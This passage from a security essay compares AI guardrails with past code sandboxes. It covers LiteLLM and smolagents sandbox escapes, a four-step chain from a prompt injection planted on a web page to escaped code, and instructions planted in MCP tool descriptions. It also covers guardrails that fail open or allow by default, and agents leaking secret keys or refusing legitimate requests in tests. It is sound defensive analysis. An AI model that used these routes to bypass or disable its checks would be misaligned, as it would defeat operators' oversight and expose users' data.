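GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026) describes the filter on the route for testing a new check as a "hand-rolled sandbox" and reports that a user could escape it and run any code in the server's process. In LiteLLM's default container image, that process ran as root, the account with the most rights. By default, only an administrator of the LiteLLM server could use the test route, so a hostile message from a customer could not exploit the flaw. Still, the feature had the weakness that defeated pysandbox, because filtering what code may contain does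 not determine which objects the code can reach once it runs.

LiteLLM's developers replaced their sandbox with RestrictedPython, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026). RestrictedPython limits code to a subset of Python and lets the application decide what that code may use. Its maintainers intend it for running untrusted code this way, but they write that it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment". LiteLLM's documentation still calls the environment for custom checks "sandboxed".

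The documented rules now resemble a capability design. A custom check can't import libraries or open files, and can use only the functions LiteLLM supplies. One of those functions makes web requests so a check can call an outside moderation service. It blocks internal addresses by default but allows public ones. Someone writing a check could therefore send customers' messages to a public address without escaping the sandbox, so it matters who writes the checks even if the sandbox works perfectly.

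A second advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), concerns the routes that administrators use to create and update guardrails on a live LiteLLM server. These routes did not apply the safeguards that LiteLLM's developers had written for the test route, a case of incomplete mediation. If the server's owner had not set a master key, LiteLLM could treat any caller as an administrator.

This advisory appeared in July 2026, two months after the other, but it describes a flaw that LiteLLM had fixed earlier, in version 1.82.0, by giving the live routes the same safety checks as the test route. Code could still escape the test route's sandbox until version 1.83.10, so for several releases the fix gave the live routes a defence that did not work.

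Security teams disagreed about how serious the missing safeguards were. LiteLLM's advisory rates the flaw as low, GitLab's entry gives it 4.7 out of 10, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives it 7.2 because code in the server's process can expose every secret available to that process. The right score depends on what an administrator could already do. The flaw adds little risk if the same person runs the whole machine, but much more if a company lets its compliance staff write checks while keeping the provider keys from them.

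### Running code that a model writes

Some agents act by writing programs instead of requesting one tool at a time. The model writes a few lines of Python that call several tools and combine the results, and the application runs the code. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, publishes smolagents, a library for such agents.

By default, smolagents runs the model's code with a local executor, an interpreter that Hugging Face wrote in Python. The executor runs inside the application's process and restricts which libraries and built-in functions the code may use. For version 1.25.0, Hugging Face's *Python code executors* described these restrictions as making the executor "suitable for running untrusted code". In the edition for version 1.26.0, Hugging Face reversed this claim and wrote that the executor "is not a security sandbox". Developers who want to run untrusted code should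 now use a remote executor, which runs it in a container or on another company's machines.

The old description was hard to reconcile with the executor's record. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026) describes an escape from version 1.14.0 in which attackers could misuse allowed modules and functions, even though the executor checked code before and during execution. Another escape followed in 2025, and NVD's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) reported that the fix for it was incomplete. Escapes also recurred in pysandbox and vm2.

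The escape from 2025 also shows how text can acquire the powers of code. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025), an attacker first needed a prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into following the attacker's instructions. In an agent that browses the web, the attack would go roughly like this:

1. Somebody plants instructions on a web page.
2. The agent reads the page, and the model writes a program that follows the instructions.
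3. The local executor runs the program in the application's process.
4. The program gets past the executor's restrictions and can then use whatever else is in the process, including the provider's key and any guardrail.

A working sandbox would stop this sequence at the fourth step. A guardrail might stop it earlier by recognising the planted instructions or rejecting the program, but once the program escapes the sandbox, it can interfere with the guardrail.

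In a tutorial on secure code execution, Hugging Face called the local executor "a first layer of security" and warned that no solution would be completely safe. A developer who read only the reference page for version 1.25.0 would have got a different impression of the risk.

A remote executor also needs care because it still exchanges data with the application. By default, smolagents uses a plain data format that can't carry code. Developers can also allow pickle, a Python format that can store more kinds of objects but can run arbitrary code when a program reads it. Hugging Face tells them to allow it only if they fully trust the remote environment. A developer who turns it on for convenience may undo much of the separation that the remote executor provides.

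### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

On 2 April, Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source packages that apply ideas from operating systems to AI agents. Its central part, Agent OS, intercepts each action an agent requests and checks it against a policy before the action runs. *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on a Microsoft blog, gives an example policy that forbids an analyst's agent from writing data, limits it to 100 calls per minute, and requires two people to approve any deletion. Microsoft supplies more than 20 adapters for existing agent libraries, so developers can usually add the toolkit in a few lines of code.

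The toolkit can apply a simple rule without relying on another model's judgement. If a policy forbids deletion, and the agent can delete records only through a tool call that the toolkit intercepts, a planted instruction cannot get a deletion past the check. This is an advantage over a guardrail that tries to recognise hostile text.

Microsoft's toolkit can refuse an action that an agent requests through it, but it can't reliably stop Python code in the same process from calling the underlying function directly. Its operating-system vocabulary can suggest stronger protection. Microsoft calls Agent OS a kernel, the name for the core of an operating system, and assigns agents to "rings" with different privileges. With a real kernel, the processor stops ordinary programs from writing to the kernel's memory. Microsoft's *Architecture* explains that the toolkit uses these terms as a metaphor: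 "The enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter". Other Python agent libraries, including LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, have the same boundary, according to the same page.

Microsoft gains speed from this arrangement, as the browser makers did. Its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* reports that evaluating a policy takes less than 0.1 milliseconds, which is the full overhead for a single agent in a single process. When agents communicate across a network, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, mostly because of the network and the checks on each agent's identity. Most model calls take far longer than that, so speed is a weaker reason to stay in the process for agents than it was for applets, which crossed the boundary thousands of times a second.

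The same document describes a gap in how the toolkit handles credentials. The toolkit controls which tools an agent may call, but it does not track which keys and access tokens the agent holds, revoke them when a task ends, or detect when the agent has collected more than it needs. Microsoft's example is an agent that receives a token for an email service during one task and still has it during the next, unrelated task. Anyone who takes over the agent during the second task also gets access to the email account.

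A policy that forbids the email tool during the second task would only partly fix this, because hostile code in the process could take the token and contact the email service without the tool. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from an external secrets manager, which would limit how long a stolen token works. It also plans to add a way to revoke credentials when an agent changes tasks. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* lists the lingering credentials as a risk that remains even when the toolkit is in use.

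For high-security deployments, Microsoft advises developers to run each agent in its own container, with the toolkit inside. The container can isolate a compromised agent from other agents and the rest of the machine. But the toolkit still shares a process with the agent's code, so hostile code in that process can tamper with the policy check and use any credential it finds.

Developers can instead run the policy engine as a sidecar, a second container next to the agent's. Code in the agent's process then can't rewrite the engine's memory. But if the tools and their credentials stay in the agent's container, that code can use them without going through the engine. To prevent this, developers also have to move the credentials out of that code's reach, for instance into a proxy that adds them to approved requests. Anthropic recommends such a proxy so that the agent never sees the credentials.

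## Who keeps a guardrail up to date and switched on?

Java's maintainers had to review every new part of the library for missing security checks, but they also decided what went into it. The developer of a guardrail often wraps software that another company owns and changes on its own schedule. If a provider adds a method to its model client, somebody has to extend the wrapper to cover it. If the provider adds a new type of tool, somebody has to find out whether the existing tool checks apply. If it retires an interface, somebody has to move the checks to the replacement.

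A retired interface is the easiest of these changes to notice, because calls to it fail. A call to a new method normally succeeds even if no check runs.

### The end of the Assistants API

The Assistants API was an OpenAI interface that stored an assistant's model, instructions and tools on the company's servers. An application kept each conversation in a "thread" and started a "run" to have the assistant respond. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company told developers in August 2025 that it would remove the interface a year later. It did so on 26 August 2026.

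OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* tells developers to replace threads with conversations, and runs with calls to its Responses interface. The application's own code now manages the loop in which the model requests tools and receives their results. A developer who had wrapped a check around a whole run therefore has to move that check into the loop.

The guide also recommended moving each assistant's instructions into a reusable prompt stored with OpenAI. But in June 2026 OpenAI announced that it was retiring reusable prompts too and scheduled their shutdown for 30 November, so a team that followed the guide had to migrate twice.

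Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit has an adapter for the Assistants API. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025) defines this adapter in terms of threads and runs. According to Microsoft's *Releases*, the company published the specification with version 3.6.0 in May 2026, less than four months before the API shut down, and the adapter now has nothing to connect to. An application that has moved to the Responses API needs a different adapter, and until its developer adds one, Microsoft's checks don't run on the new calls.

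### Twenty adapters and five languages

Microsoft needs more than 20 adapters because each agent library has its own place to attach a check. It uses callback handlers in one library, plugins in another and middleware in a third. The adapter specification covers ten libraries, and the protection differs between them.

For the LangChain library, the adapter checks a tool's name and arguments before the tool runs. For smolagents, Microsoft recommends a function that the library calls after each step, when a tool may already have acted. It replaces an older wrapper that intercepted the tools. Microsoft prefers using a library's official hooks to replacing the library's functions while the program runs. Official hooks are probably less likely to break when the library changes, but the one for smolagents runs later than the wrapper did.

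The adapter for AutoGen, another agent library, inspects tool calls only if it can load a particular AutoGen class. Otherwise it scans only the text of messages. If AutoGen's developers renamed that class, an application could keep running without checking tool calls.

Microsoft also maintains the toolkit in five programming languages. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* reports that the versions use different prefixes for agent identifiers: `did:mesh` in Python and .NET, and `did:agentmesh` in TypeScript, Rust and Go. If a security team writes a rule to stop agents whose identifiers begin with `did:mesh` from deleting records, the rule won't match an agent written in TypeScript. If no other rule matches, the toolkit applies the policy's default, which Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026) sets to "allow" unless the team changes it.

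Microsoft suggests writing rules that match both forms. It planned to settle on one form in version 4.0, but the release notes for 4.0.0 don't mention the change.

When Microsoft introduced its Agent Control Specification, a portable description of where an agent's policy checks belong, it called current enforcement "scattered, framework-specific, and disconnected" from the agent's lifecycle. A shared specification could spare developers from writing the same policy several times, but somebody would still have to connect it to each library and repair the connection when the library changed.

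### Release histories and missing patches

Microsoft published ten releases of the toolkit between 22 April and 9 June 2026. Version 4.0.0 merged 45 Python packages into five, which could break existing applications, although Microsoft left redirects under the old names. The same release contained more than 15 security fixes, including some for authorisation bypasses, so a team that delayed the migration also missed those fixes.

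The toolkit is still a public preview, and Microsoft warns that it may change in further breaking ways. Microsoft promises to keep an adapter's older methods working for at least two minor releases. In the spring of 2026, that period could have been as short as 11 days. Rubin Lake, a consultancy that reviewed the project, found 265 open issues and one maintainer doing much of the work.

OpenAI's Guardrails library has changed much more slowly. OpenAI labels the Python version a preview, and in June 2026 AppSec Santa's *OpenAI Guardrails* still listed version 0.2.1, from December 2025, as the latest. OpenAI has kept updating the ordinary client that the library wraps, and released version 3.41.0 of it on 28 October (OpenAI, 2026). A wrapper around a few stable methods may need little work, so a long gap between releases doesn't necessarily mean neglect. But users of version 0.2.1 have no new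 checks for methods that OpenAI added to the client after that version came out.

Arcjet's add-on for the OpenAI Agents SDK supports only SDK versions below 1.0, according to Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents security guide*. The company advises developers to pin the SDK version and review each minor release. The add-on doesn't cover voice sessions, sandboxed agents, or the tools that operate a computer or run commands, so developers who use any of these features need another check.

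Keeping up with releases doesn't help if there is no fix to install. When the security company X41 disclosed the flaw in LiteLLM's custom checks in April 2026, it said in its advisory that no patch was available. The version sent to a security mailing list left out the workarounds, and Solar Designer (2026) copied them into a reply. The workarounds included blocking the vulnerable route and not running the server as root.

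Updating immediately also has risks, as the malicious release of guardrails-ai in May showed. A team that waits a few days before updating is less likely to install such a release, but it gets security fixes later.

These cases come from a handful of products, several with unusually candid documentation. They show how a guardrail can become outdated, but not how often this happens.

### A check that depends on a retiring model

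Many guardrails use an AI model to judge text, and providers retire models as well as interfaces. In November 2026, OpenAI listed more than 30 upcoming retirements. GPT-4.1 mini, the default model in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, was among them and is due to shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six.

OpenAI published accuracy figures for this check with four models, all of which it is retiring by the same date. It suggests replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-6 Luna and advises developers to compare the old and new models on representative requests. Developers may also have to choose a new threshold, the confidence score above which the check raises an alarm, because two models can give the same message different scores.

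A developer who misses the deadline may not notice. When a check fails to run, the Guardrails client by default continues as if the check had found nothing. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure. If the retired name produces the same kind of error, the jailbreak check will stop working on 14 January and the shop's assistant will keep answering customers.

### Fail open, fail closed and allow by default

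OpenAI calls this default "fail-safe" mode. Security engineers would call it failing open. Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe defaults" to mean almost the opposite, a system that denies access unless someone has granted it. Developers can switch to what OpenAI calls "fail-secure" mode, which raises an error when a check breaks.

There is a case for failing open. If a shop's guardrail fails closed and the checking model is unavailable for an hour, customers can't use the assistant during that time, even to ask when the shop opens. Failing open is harder to defend if the assistant can issue refunds.

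Some other makers instead ship checks that detect a problem without acting on it. Guardrails AI, which publishes the guardrails-ai library, and the security company Mend both offer jailbreak checks of this kind.

| Product | Situation | Default result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Guardrails client | A check fails to run | The request continues |
| Arcjet's direct check | The check fails to run | The request continues unless the application tests for the failure |
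| Microsoft's toolkit | Evaluating a policy raises an error | The toolkit denies the action |
| Microsoft's toolkit | No policy is loaded | The toolkit allows every action |
| Guardrails AI's jailbreak validator | The validator finds a jailbreak | "noop", meaning no action |
| Mend's *Jailbreak Detection* | The check finds a jailbreak | The check doesn't trigger enforcement |

Microsoft's *ADR 0013* (2026), a record of the design decision, explains why errors block actions. If errors let actions through, an attacker who could cause one could bypass every rule. The record also argues that such errors would be silent, whereas people notice a wrongly denied action and fix the problem quickly. Microsoft accepted that a mistake in a policy would block legitimate work, and provided no setting to change the behaviour.

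That reasoning would also count against allowing everything when no policy is loaded, since that also gives no warning. Microsoft describes a developer who adds the toolkit to an agent but forgets the policy files. The dashboard shows the agent as "governed" although no rule applies to it. For production, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies whatever the rules don't explicitly allow. It also plans to add a warning at start-up.

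The specification is also inconsistent about outside policy engines, which the toolkit can consult when none of its own rules match. In one section, Microsoft requires the toolkit to deny the action when communication with such an engine fails. In another, it requires the toolkit to skip any engine that reports an error and, if all of them do, to apply the policy's default, which allows the action unless somebody has changed it.

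It helps if operators can tell a broken check from a working one. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* report that an engine in NeMo Guardrails now distinguishes a message blocked by policy from a check that failed to run. Arcjet advises developers to count how many times a tool's function runs during a test and confirm that the count stays at zero when the check refuses the call or is unavailable. A developer could repeat such a test daily with a harmless message that the guardrail should block.

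### Ninety true alarms and 9,999 false ones

Developers may weaken a guardrail that is current and switched on if it causes enough trouble. In an invented example, the shop's assistant handles 1,000,000 calls, 100 of them hostile. The input check detects 90% of the hostile calls and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| Messages | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
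| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, although the check classifies about 99% of messages correctly. If a person spent two minutes on each alarm, the shop would pay for about 336 hours of work to find 90 attacks, and would still miss ten. If the check blocks messages automatically, it blocks 9,999 innocent ones.

Let h be the share of messages that are hostile, d the share of those that the check detects, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then:

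```
d × h / (d × h + f × (1 − h))
```

When h is very small, f dominates the result. For half the alarms to be real in this example, the shop would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of its current rate.

This problem is easy to miss in a benchmark that contains many attacks. OpenAI tested its jailbreak check on 4,000 conversations, half of them hostile. With GPT-4.1 mini set to detect 90% of the attacks, about 97% of the alarms were real. The formula then gives a false-alarm rate of about 3%. At the shop, the same check would raise about 30,000 false alarms per million calls, and only 0.3% of its alarms would be real.

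OpenAI also measured how many attacks each model detected when false alarms were limited to 1%. GPT-4.1 detected nearly all of them. GPT-4.1 mini detected none, probably because its confidence scores were too coarse for any threshold to meet the limit. GPT-4.1 typically took 3 seconds to return a result, about twice as long as the default.

Some narrower checks do much better. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* describes one that looks for the strange strings of text that a certain automated attack adds to a prompt. It caught 49 of 50 such attacks and wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless prompts, or about 400 per million. But it is intended only for English, and NVIDIA warns of significantly more false alarms on other languages and on code.

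Agents make false alarms more disruptive because one task can involve many checks. If each check independently has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping the agent, a harmless task with ten checks has almost a 10% chance of being interrupted.

### The pressure to loosen a check

Customers complain when they get a refusal, but an attack that gets through may go unnoticed. A developer who wants fewer complaints can raise the threshold, record alarms without blocking anything, or remove the check. OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 and raising it to between 0.8 and 0.9 if the check flags too many harmless messages. This tuning is normal, but it lets more attacks through. If a higher threshold cut the shop's false alarm rate to 0.1% and its detection rate to 60%, the check would raise about 1,000 false alarms instead of 9,999 but miss 40 attacks instead of 10.

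A guardrail that only records what it finds, or whose threshold is so high that it rarely raises an alarm, would be much like a Security Manager whose users had granted every permission. In both cases, developers notice the check's drawbacks every day but rarely see its benefit.

We can only guess how far the similarity goes. Researchers found overly permissive policies in real Java programs, but the guardrail makers' documentation shows only that checks are easy to loosen and that some don't block anything by default. It doesn't show how many developers keep those defaults or weaken checks after complaints.

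The causes also differ. A patient Java developer could add the permissions missing from a policy, and the shop's developer can likewise correct a fixed limit on refunds. But a text classifier will keep flagging some harmless messages however carefully the developer configures it, so the complaints and the temptation to loosen the check will continue.

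## Which sandbox lessons do not carry over to guardrails?

An attacker who wrote a Java applet, Python script or vm2 plugin could run their own code inside the process they were attacking. A customer who types a message to an online shop's assistant cannot, and this difference is the best reason to doubt that guardrails will fail as sandboxes did.

### Hostile text has no access to memory

Most of the sandbox escapes used operations that a customer who can only send messages can't perform. The people who broke pysandbox altered Python's table of built-in functions, and those who broke vm2 followed references from one object to another. A wrapper therefore doesn't need a sandbox to be tamper-proof against that customer.

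The exception is a bug that lets input text trigger code execution, such as Log4Shell. Any program that reads untrusted input can have such a bug, with or without a guardrail.

An attacker who can supply only text can still try to mislead the check or the model. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports a warning about misleading the model, issued by Microsoft's incident response team and dated 30 June 2026. When an application connects to a tool server through the MCP standard, the server sends a description of each tool, which the model uses to choose between them. Anyone who controls a description can plant instructions in it. The agent may then send sensitive data out through a tool call that looks normal, without any malicious code running or anyone tampering with the guardrail.

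The history of sandboxes offers few lessons about models that mistake data for instructions. That mistake leads to a more familiar problem. The agent becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, as Tymshare's compiler was. A guardrail in the same process is well placed to inspect the agent's tool calls, but it can stop a call from leaking data only if something about the call reveals the leak.

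Guardrails lose this advantage once hostile code gets into the process. Even an assistant that never executes what the model writes can load a compromised library.

### A model client has few entry points

Java's maintainers had to keep permission checks in more than 1,000 methods. OpenAI's Guardrails client for Python covers three, and a plain chat application may need only one of those, which is less to cover than even the small library of Java 1.0. The application's developer can put the model call in a single function, search the source code for other calls, and write an automated test that fails if a colleague adds one.

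An agent with tools needs checks in more places, because each tool can have its own effects. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes a demonstration agent that answers questions from a bank's customers. The agent was supposed to verify authorisation before it read or changed the data of sensitive customers, such as VIPs. It had a sound, well-tested check for deposit accounts, but the services for loans, brokerage and client records were added later, and none of them called that check. HotJava's unchecked network function was the same kind of gap.

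Microsoft found the gap with ASSERT, a tool that turns a written requirement into test conversations and records what the agent does. Microsoft then compared three versions of the agent on the same 72 prompts. The original broke the authorisation requirement in 8% of cases, a version with more defensive instructions in 6%, and a version with a fixed rule in none. The difference between 8% and 6% may be only one or two prompts. No version mishandled legitimate requests.

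The fixed rule's result is easier to trust because anyone can read the rule. Each service labels its records with a risk tier, and the rule withholds any record in a sensitive tier and refers the user to a separate portal. It worked for all the services without new code for each one. But coverage still depends on developers adding the labels. The published rule treats an unlabeled record as standard, so it would not withhold sensitive records from a new service that omitted the labels.

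With MCP, the set of tools can also change while the application's code stays the same, whereas Java's library stayed much the same between releases. The application receives its list of tools when it connects to a server, and anybody can run a server. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* (2026) points out that the protocol has no built-in policy check before a call runs.

Checking every call may not be enough either. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that may read a customer database and may also post messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. It could read the customer list and post it in a public channel, although the policy allows both steps. Mullan saw a similar problem with combinations of Java permissions. An agent with n tools needs n checks on individual calls, but the number of ways to use one tool and then a different one is:

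```
n × (n − 1)
```

An agent with 20 tools can call two different tools in 380 ordered pairs, and longer sequences add more combinations. Most pairs are harmless, but somebody has to work out which are not. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit currently checks each call separately, and Microsoft plans to add policies for sequences of calls.

A single tool can also open up a very large interface, since a tool that runs any command on a computer gives an agent most of what the operating system offers. The argument from a small interface is therefore convincing for a chat application and for the shop's assistant, which has a few narrow tools, but it does not hold for an agent with a command line.

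### Guardrails inspect malicious data

Mullan wrote in 2021 that the Security Manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous issues that industry leaders had identified the year before. The examples included improper input validation, where a program accepts data without checking it properly, and an attack in which a hostile XML document makes the program reading it fetch something from elsewhere.

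The Security Manager restricted what code could do. In attacks like these, the code is often allowed to open the file or connection, and the problem is the data that controls it. Mullan and Buckley later wrote that most contemporary threats involve malicious data, which the Security Manager was "ill equipped" to defend against.

Java's maintainers had already begun to add checks on the data itself. Since 2017, developers have been able to filter incoming data before Java deserializes it (rebuilds objects from a stream of bytes). Since Java 23, they have also been able to start a program with a configuration file that stops XML documents from causing outbound connections.

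The maintainers who retired the Security Manager gave up on confining code and put more effort into checking data. Those checks run in the same process as the code they protect, so the maintainers did not reject in-process checks altogether. Guardrails also examine data, which makes this a better precedent for them than the applet sandbox.

It is only a precedent, though. Mullan's figure shows that a permission system misses many kinds of weakness, but it does not show that a data filter catches them. The list also dates from 2020, before prompt injection was a recognised problem.

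### Rules give answers and classifiers give estimates

Java's data filters check conditions that have definite answers, an advantage many guardrails lack. A filter can test whether a class is on a list of permitted classes, or whether a document refers to an outside address. The Security Manager's checks also had definite answers, because the policy determined whether a given piece of code could open a given file. The exploits in Java's history made the runtime get those answers wrong.

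An honest employee and a fraudster could both write to a bank's agent, "My manager has approved this, so please skip the check." A classifier can only estimate how likely such a message is to be harmful, so it will misjudge some messages even if its code has no bugs.

Microsoft tested this kind of judgement on the same demonstration agent. Some users pressed it to act on authority they had not proved, and no field in the request distinguished them from legitimate users. Microsoft ran three versions of the agent on 120 new cases:

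- The original had instructions that authentication (proving who you are) is not the same as authorisation, and it also looked for suspicious keywords.
- The second had stricter instructions.
- The third used a classifier to judge each request.

Neither the stricter instructions nor the classifier let any forbidden behaviour through, but the agent with stricter instructions mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, compared with 27% for the agent with the classifier.

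The agent failed 27% of legitimate requests both with and without the classifier. These failures include other mistakes as well as wrongful refusals, so the 27% is not simply the classifier's false-alarm rate. The classifier seems to have stopped the coercion without making the agent less useful overall, but a bank would still be unhappy with an agent that fails this often.

The classifier's perfect score against coercion is also less certain than the fixed rule's. Nobody can read a classifier and confirm that it will catch every coercive message, so the evidence is only as good as the sample. If a test of n hostile cases produces no failures, statisticians can say with about 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below roughly:

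```
3 / n
```

That limit would be 2.5% if all 120 cases had been hostile, but some were legitimate, so the real limit is higher. Microsoft generated the cases artificially and presents the results as an illustration of its method, making no claim about how often such failures happen in real use. Determined adversaries generally lower a check's detection rate by adapting their wording to it.

Some guardrail checks don't require estimates. The shop's refund limit, for example, is as definite as a file permission. Microsoft recommends a fixed rule when a field in the request is enough to decide, and a classifier otherwise.

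### Microsoft's 26.67% and 0%

Another of Microsoft's tests seems to show a large advantage for fixed rules. Microsoft reported in April 2026 that an agent protected only by safety instructions in its prompt violated policy on 12 of 45 harmful prompts (26.67%). The harmful prompts were divided equally among openly destructive commands, attempts to override the agent's instructions, and false claims of authority or urgency. The test also included 15 valid requests.

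For comparison, *Agent Control Plane*, the page for an earlier package that the toolkit builds on, reports a violation rate of 0% with fixed rules in place. The package blocked all 45 hostile prompts and allowed all 15 valid ones.

These numbers make the comparison look much stronger than it is. *Benchmark*, the test's documentation, says the baseline "simulates an LLM" (large language model) with a safety prompt, and gives an average response time of 0.02 milliseconds, far too fast for a real model. The 26.67% therefore appears to come from a small program that imitated a model, so it doesn't measure how often a real model would disobey a safety prompt.

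The 0% is believable but unsurprising, because the rules fitted the test very closely. They allowed only database queries that read data, and file access in one directory. The valid prompts asked for read-only operations, while the openly destructive ones asked for changes and deletions. The result does illustrate that a persuasive message can't change a fixed rule's verdict. But a set of separate prompts can't show whether an agent would combine two permitted actions, like the database query and the Slack message, into a harmful one.

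### Accidents and ordinary misuse

A sandbox for hostile code has failed if a skilled attacker can escape from it, but much of what a guardrail can usefully prevent involves no attacker.

The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026) tested three agents on data-handling tasks with simulated users and tools. None of the agents completed every task both correctly and safely. They often finished the job but looked at information they didn't need or sent it to someone who shouldn't have received it. The institutes treat such leaks as a major problem distinct from deliberate theft. They used AI models to judge the results and found gaps in how those models interpreted what happened, so the findings are better evidence that the problem exists than of its exact size.

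*How agents fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment in which a wrapper could detect failures of this kind. Two models worked on plausible tasks in a directory of prepared files. The wrapper intercepted every tool call and searched its inputs and outputs for telltale text patterns. The models handled prompt injection well, but copied secret keys for Amazon's cloud service into documentation and read a system file of user accounts because a user had asked them to. In one case, the more capable model made a security problem worse by being too helpful.

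The agents in these tasks had no reason to disable the wrapper, so it did not have to be tamper-proof to be useful. The experiment used it to detect failures, but a developer could use a similar wrapper to block calls that contain a secret key. A pattern search can find keys because they have a recognisable format, but it would miss a confidential paragraph about a customer if the paragraph had no such format, as may be the case.

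The bank agent's fixed rule is more direct evidence that a check can prevent ordinary misuse, since it reduced observed violations to zero. The simulated users pressured the agent only with words, so the rule would have produced the same results inside or outside the agent's process. In May, Microsoft (2026) presented sample agents with in-process checks for several industries, including a retail agent with rules against refund fraud.

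NetBeans' veto on exit calls had a similarly modest purpose. Such a check has to cover the routes that people and agents take in their normal work. It can do that well even if an attacker who could run code in the process would find a way around it.

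## Where else can the check be placed?

After abandoning pysandbox, Stinner advised people to put the whole Python process inside an external sandbox. Programmers who build sandboxes this way run hostile code in its own process rather than trying to hide dangerous functions from it. The code can't act directly and can only send requests to a trusted process through one narrow channel.

### PyPy's controller

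PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, had a sandbox made of two processes. A trusted program called the controller started a special version of PyPy, which ran the untrusted code. According to PyPy's documentation, the developers built this version by replacing every call to an outside function with a short piece of code that writes the request to a pipe, a channel between processes, and waits for the answer.

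Suppose that an untrusted script wants to read a price list:

1. The script calls Python's ordinary function for opening files. The sandbox doesn't restrict what the script may contain.
2. The sandboxed PyPy doesn't contact the operating system. It writes the name of the operation and the file to the pipe.
3. The controller looks for the file in a directory tree that it has made up for this script. The tree can contain real files or objects that only behave like files.
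4. If the file is there, the controller stores it under a number and sends back the number, which the script treats as an open file.
5. To read the file, the sandboxed PyPy sends the number, and the controller returns the text.

Stinner had tried to cut every chain of references from the untrusted code's objects to the dangerous functions. PyPy's developers instead replaced the dangerous functions with ones that send requests to the controller, so a script could follow references anywhere in its process without reaching a dangerous function.

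An attacker could still try to exploit a memory-corruption bug in the compiled program to make it call the operating system directly. PyPy's developers considered this unlikely because they generated the program's C code automatically and added extra run-time checks. The controller also had to be correct. If it received an unsupported request, it crashed and the script's process ended, so the sandbox failed closed.

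The sandbox still needed maintenance. *A second life for the Sandbox* (Rigo, 2019) explains that PyPy's core developers had mostly neglected it because it had few users and took too much effort. Java's maintainers gave similar reasons for retiring the Security Manager. Anvil, a company still using a very old version of PyPy's sandbox, paid for a month of work to revive it.

*Sandbox 2* (Rigo, 2019) presented the resulting design, in which requests resemble those an ordinary program makes to an operating system. The controller reads or writes the sandboxed process's memory to exchange data. The sandboxed PyPy can make any request, and whoever writes the controller decides which ones to support. This gives the controller more responsibility, but Rigo hoped that most future changes would affect only the controller. PyPy's documentation still describes the old version as unmaintained and the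 new one as in progress.

### Browsers remove their plugins

Browser makers separated untrusted code from the rest of the program on a much larger scale. Java, Flash and other plugins used to connect to browsers through NPAPI, an interface from the Netscape era. Chromium Blog's *The road to safer, more stable, and flashier Flash* (2012) described NPAPI as a thin layer between the browser and a native application (a program that runs directly on the processor). NPAPI made it difficult or impossible for Google to extend Chrome's sandbox to pages with plugins.

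Mozilla first moved some plugins out of Firefox's process to stop them from crashing the browser. *Mozilla Adds Firefox Plug-in Crash Protection* (Prince, 2010) reports that the version released in June 2010 kept running when a plugin failed. Mozilla's *Firefox/Crash Protection* explains that this version ran Flash, QuickTime and Silverlight in a separate process. A separate process prevents a plugin from overwriting the browser's memory, but the plugin can still open the user's files if the operating system allows it.

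Google and Adobe spent about two years moving Flash to a new interface that allowed a real sandbox. Flash crashes also fell by about 20%. Google then decided to drop the old interface, NPAPI. Chromium Blog's *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013) blamed it for crashes, security incidents and complex code, and estimated that only six NPAPI plugins had been used by more than 5% of Chrome's users in the previous month. Google expected to finish by the end of 2014, but the last step came in September 2015, according to Chromium's *NPAPI deprecation*.

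| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 2010 | Firefox 3.6.4 runs three plugins in a separate process on Windows and Linux |
| August 2012 | Google announces that Flash runs in a sandbox for all Chrome users on Windows |
| April 2015 | Chrome 42 disables NPAPI plugins by default |
| September 2015 | Chrome 45 removes support for them |
| March 2017 | Firefox 52 drops all of them except Flash |
| January 2021 | Firefox 85 drops Flash |

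Mozilla waited until new browser features could do most of what the plugins had done. When it dropped Flash, it left users no setting to turn it back on.

Browser makers got another reason to separate code in 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre, a group of attacks that exploit how processors work ahead on instructions they may not need. Google (2018) explained that untrusted code might be able to read any memory in its process. Chrome therefore began putting different websites in different processes.

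Chrome security engineers awhalley, creis and colleagues concluded in *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* that browser makers must keep sensitive data away from untrustworthy code "rather than relying on in-process checks". They warned that Spectre could affect any software that runs code from several sources and tries to isolate them within one process. That description also fits object-capability languages. They estimated that using separate processes increased Chrome's memory use by about 10%, and by more on many Android devices. They also relied on the hardware and the operating system to keep processes apart, because a browser can't do that by itself.

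### Who holds the key

Developers can move a guardrail out of an AI application in several ways, but the move does little against hostile code, or a developer who skips the guardrail, if the application still holds the provider key. Either can use the key to call the provider without the check. The key is the kind of sensitive data that Chrome's engineers wanted to keep out of reach.

| Place of the check | Who holds the provider's key? | What happens if the application skips the guardrail? |
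|---|---|---|
| A library in the application | The application | The model answers without a check |
| A gateway | The gateway | A direct call fails, unless the application has another key and can reach the provider |
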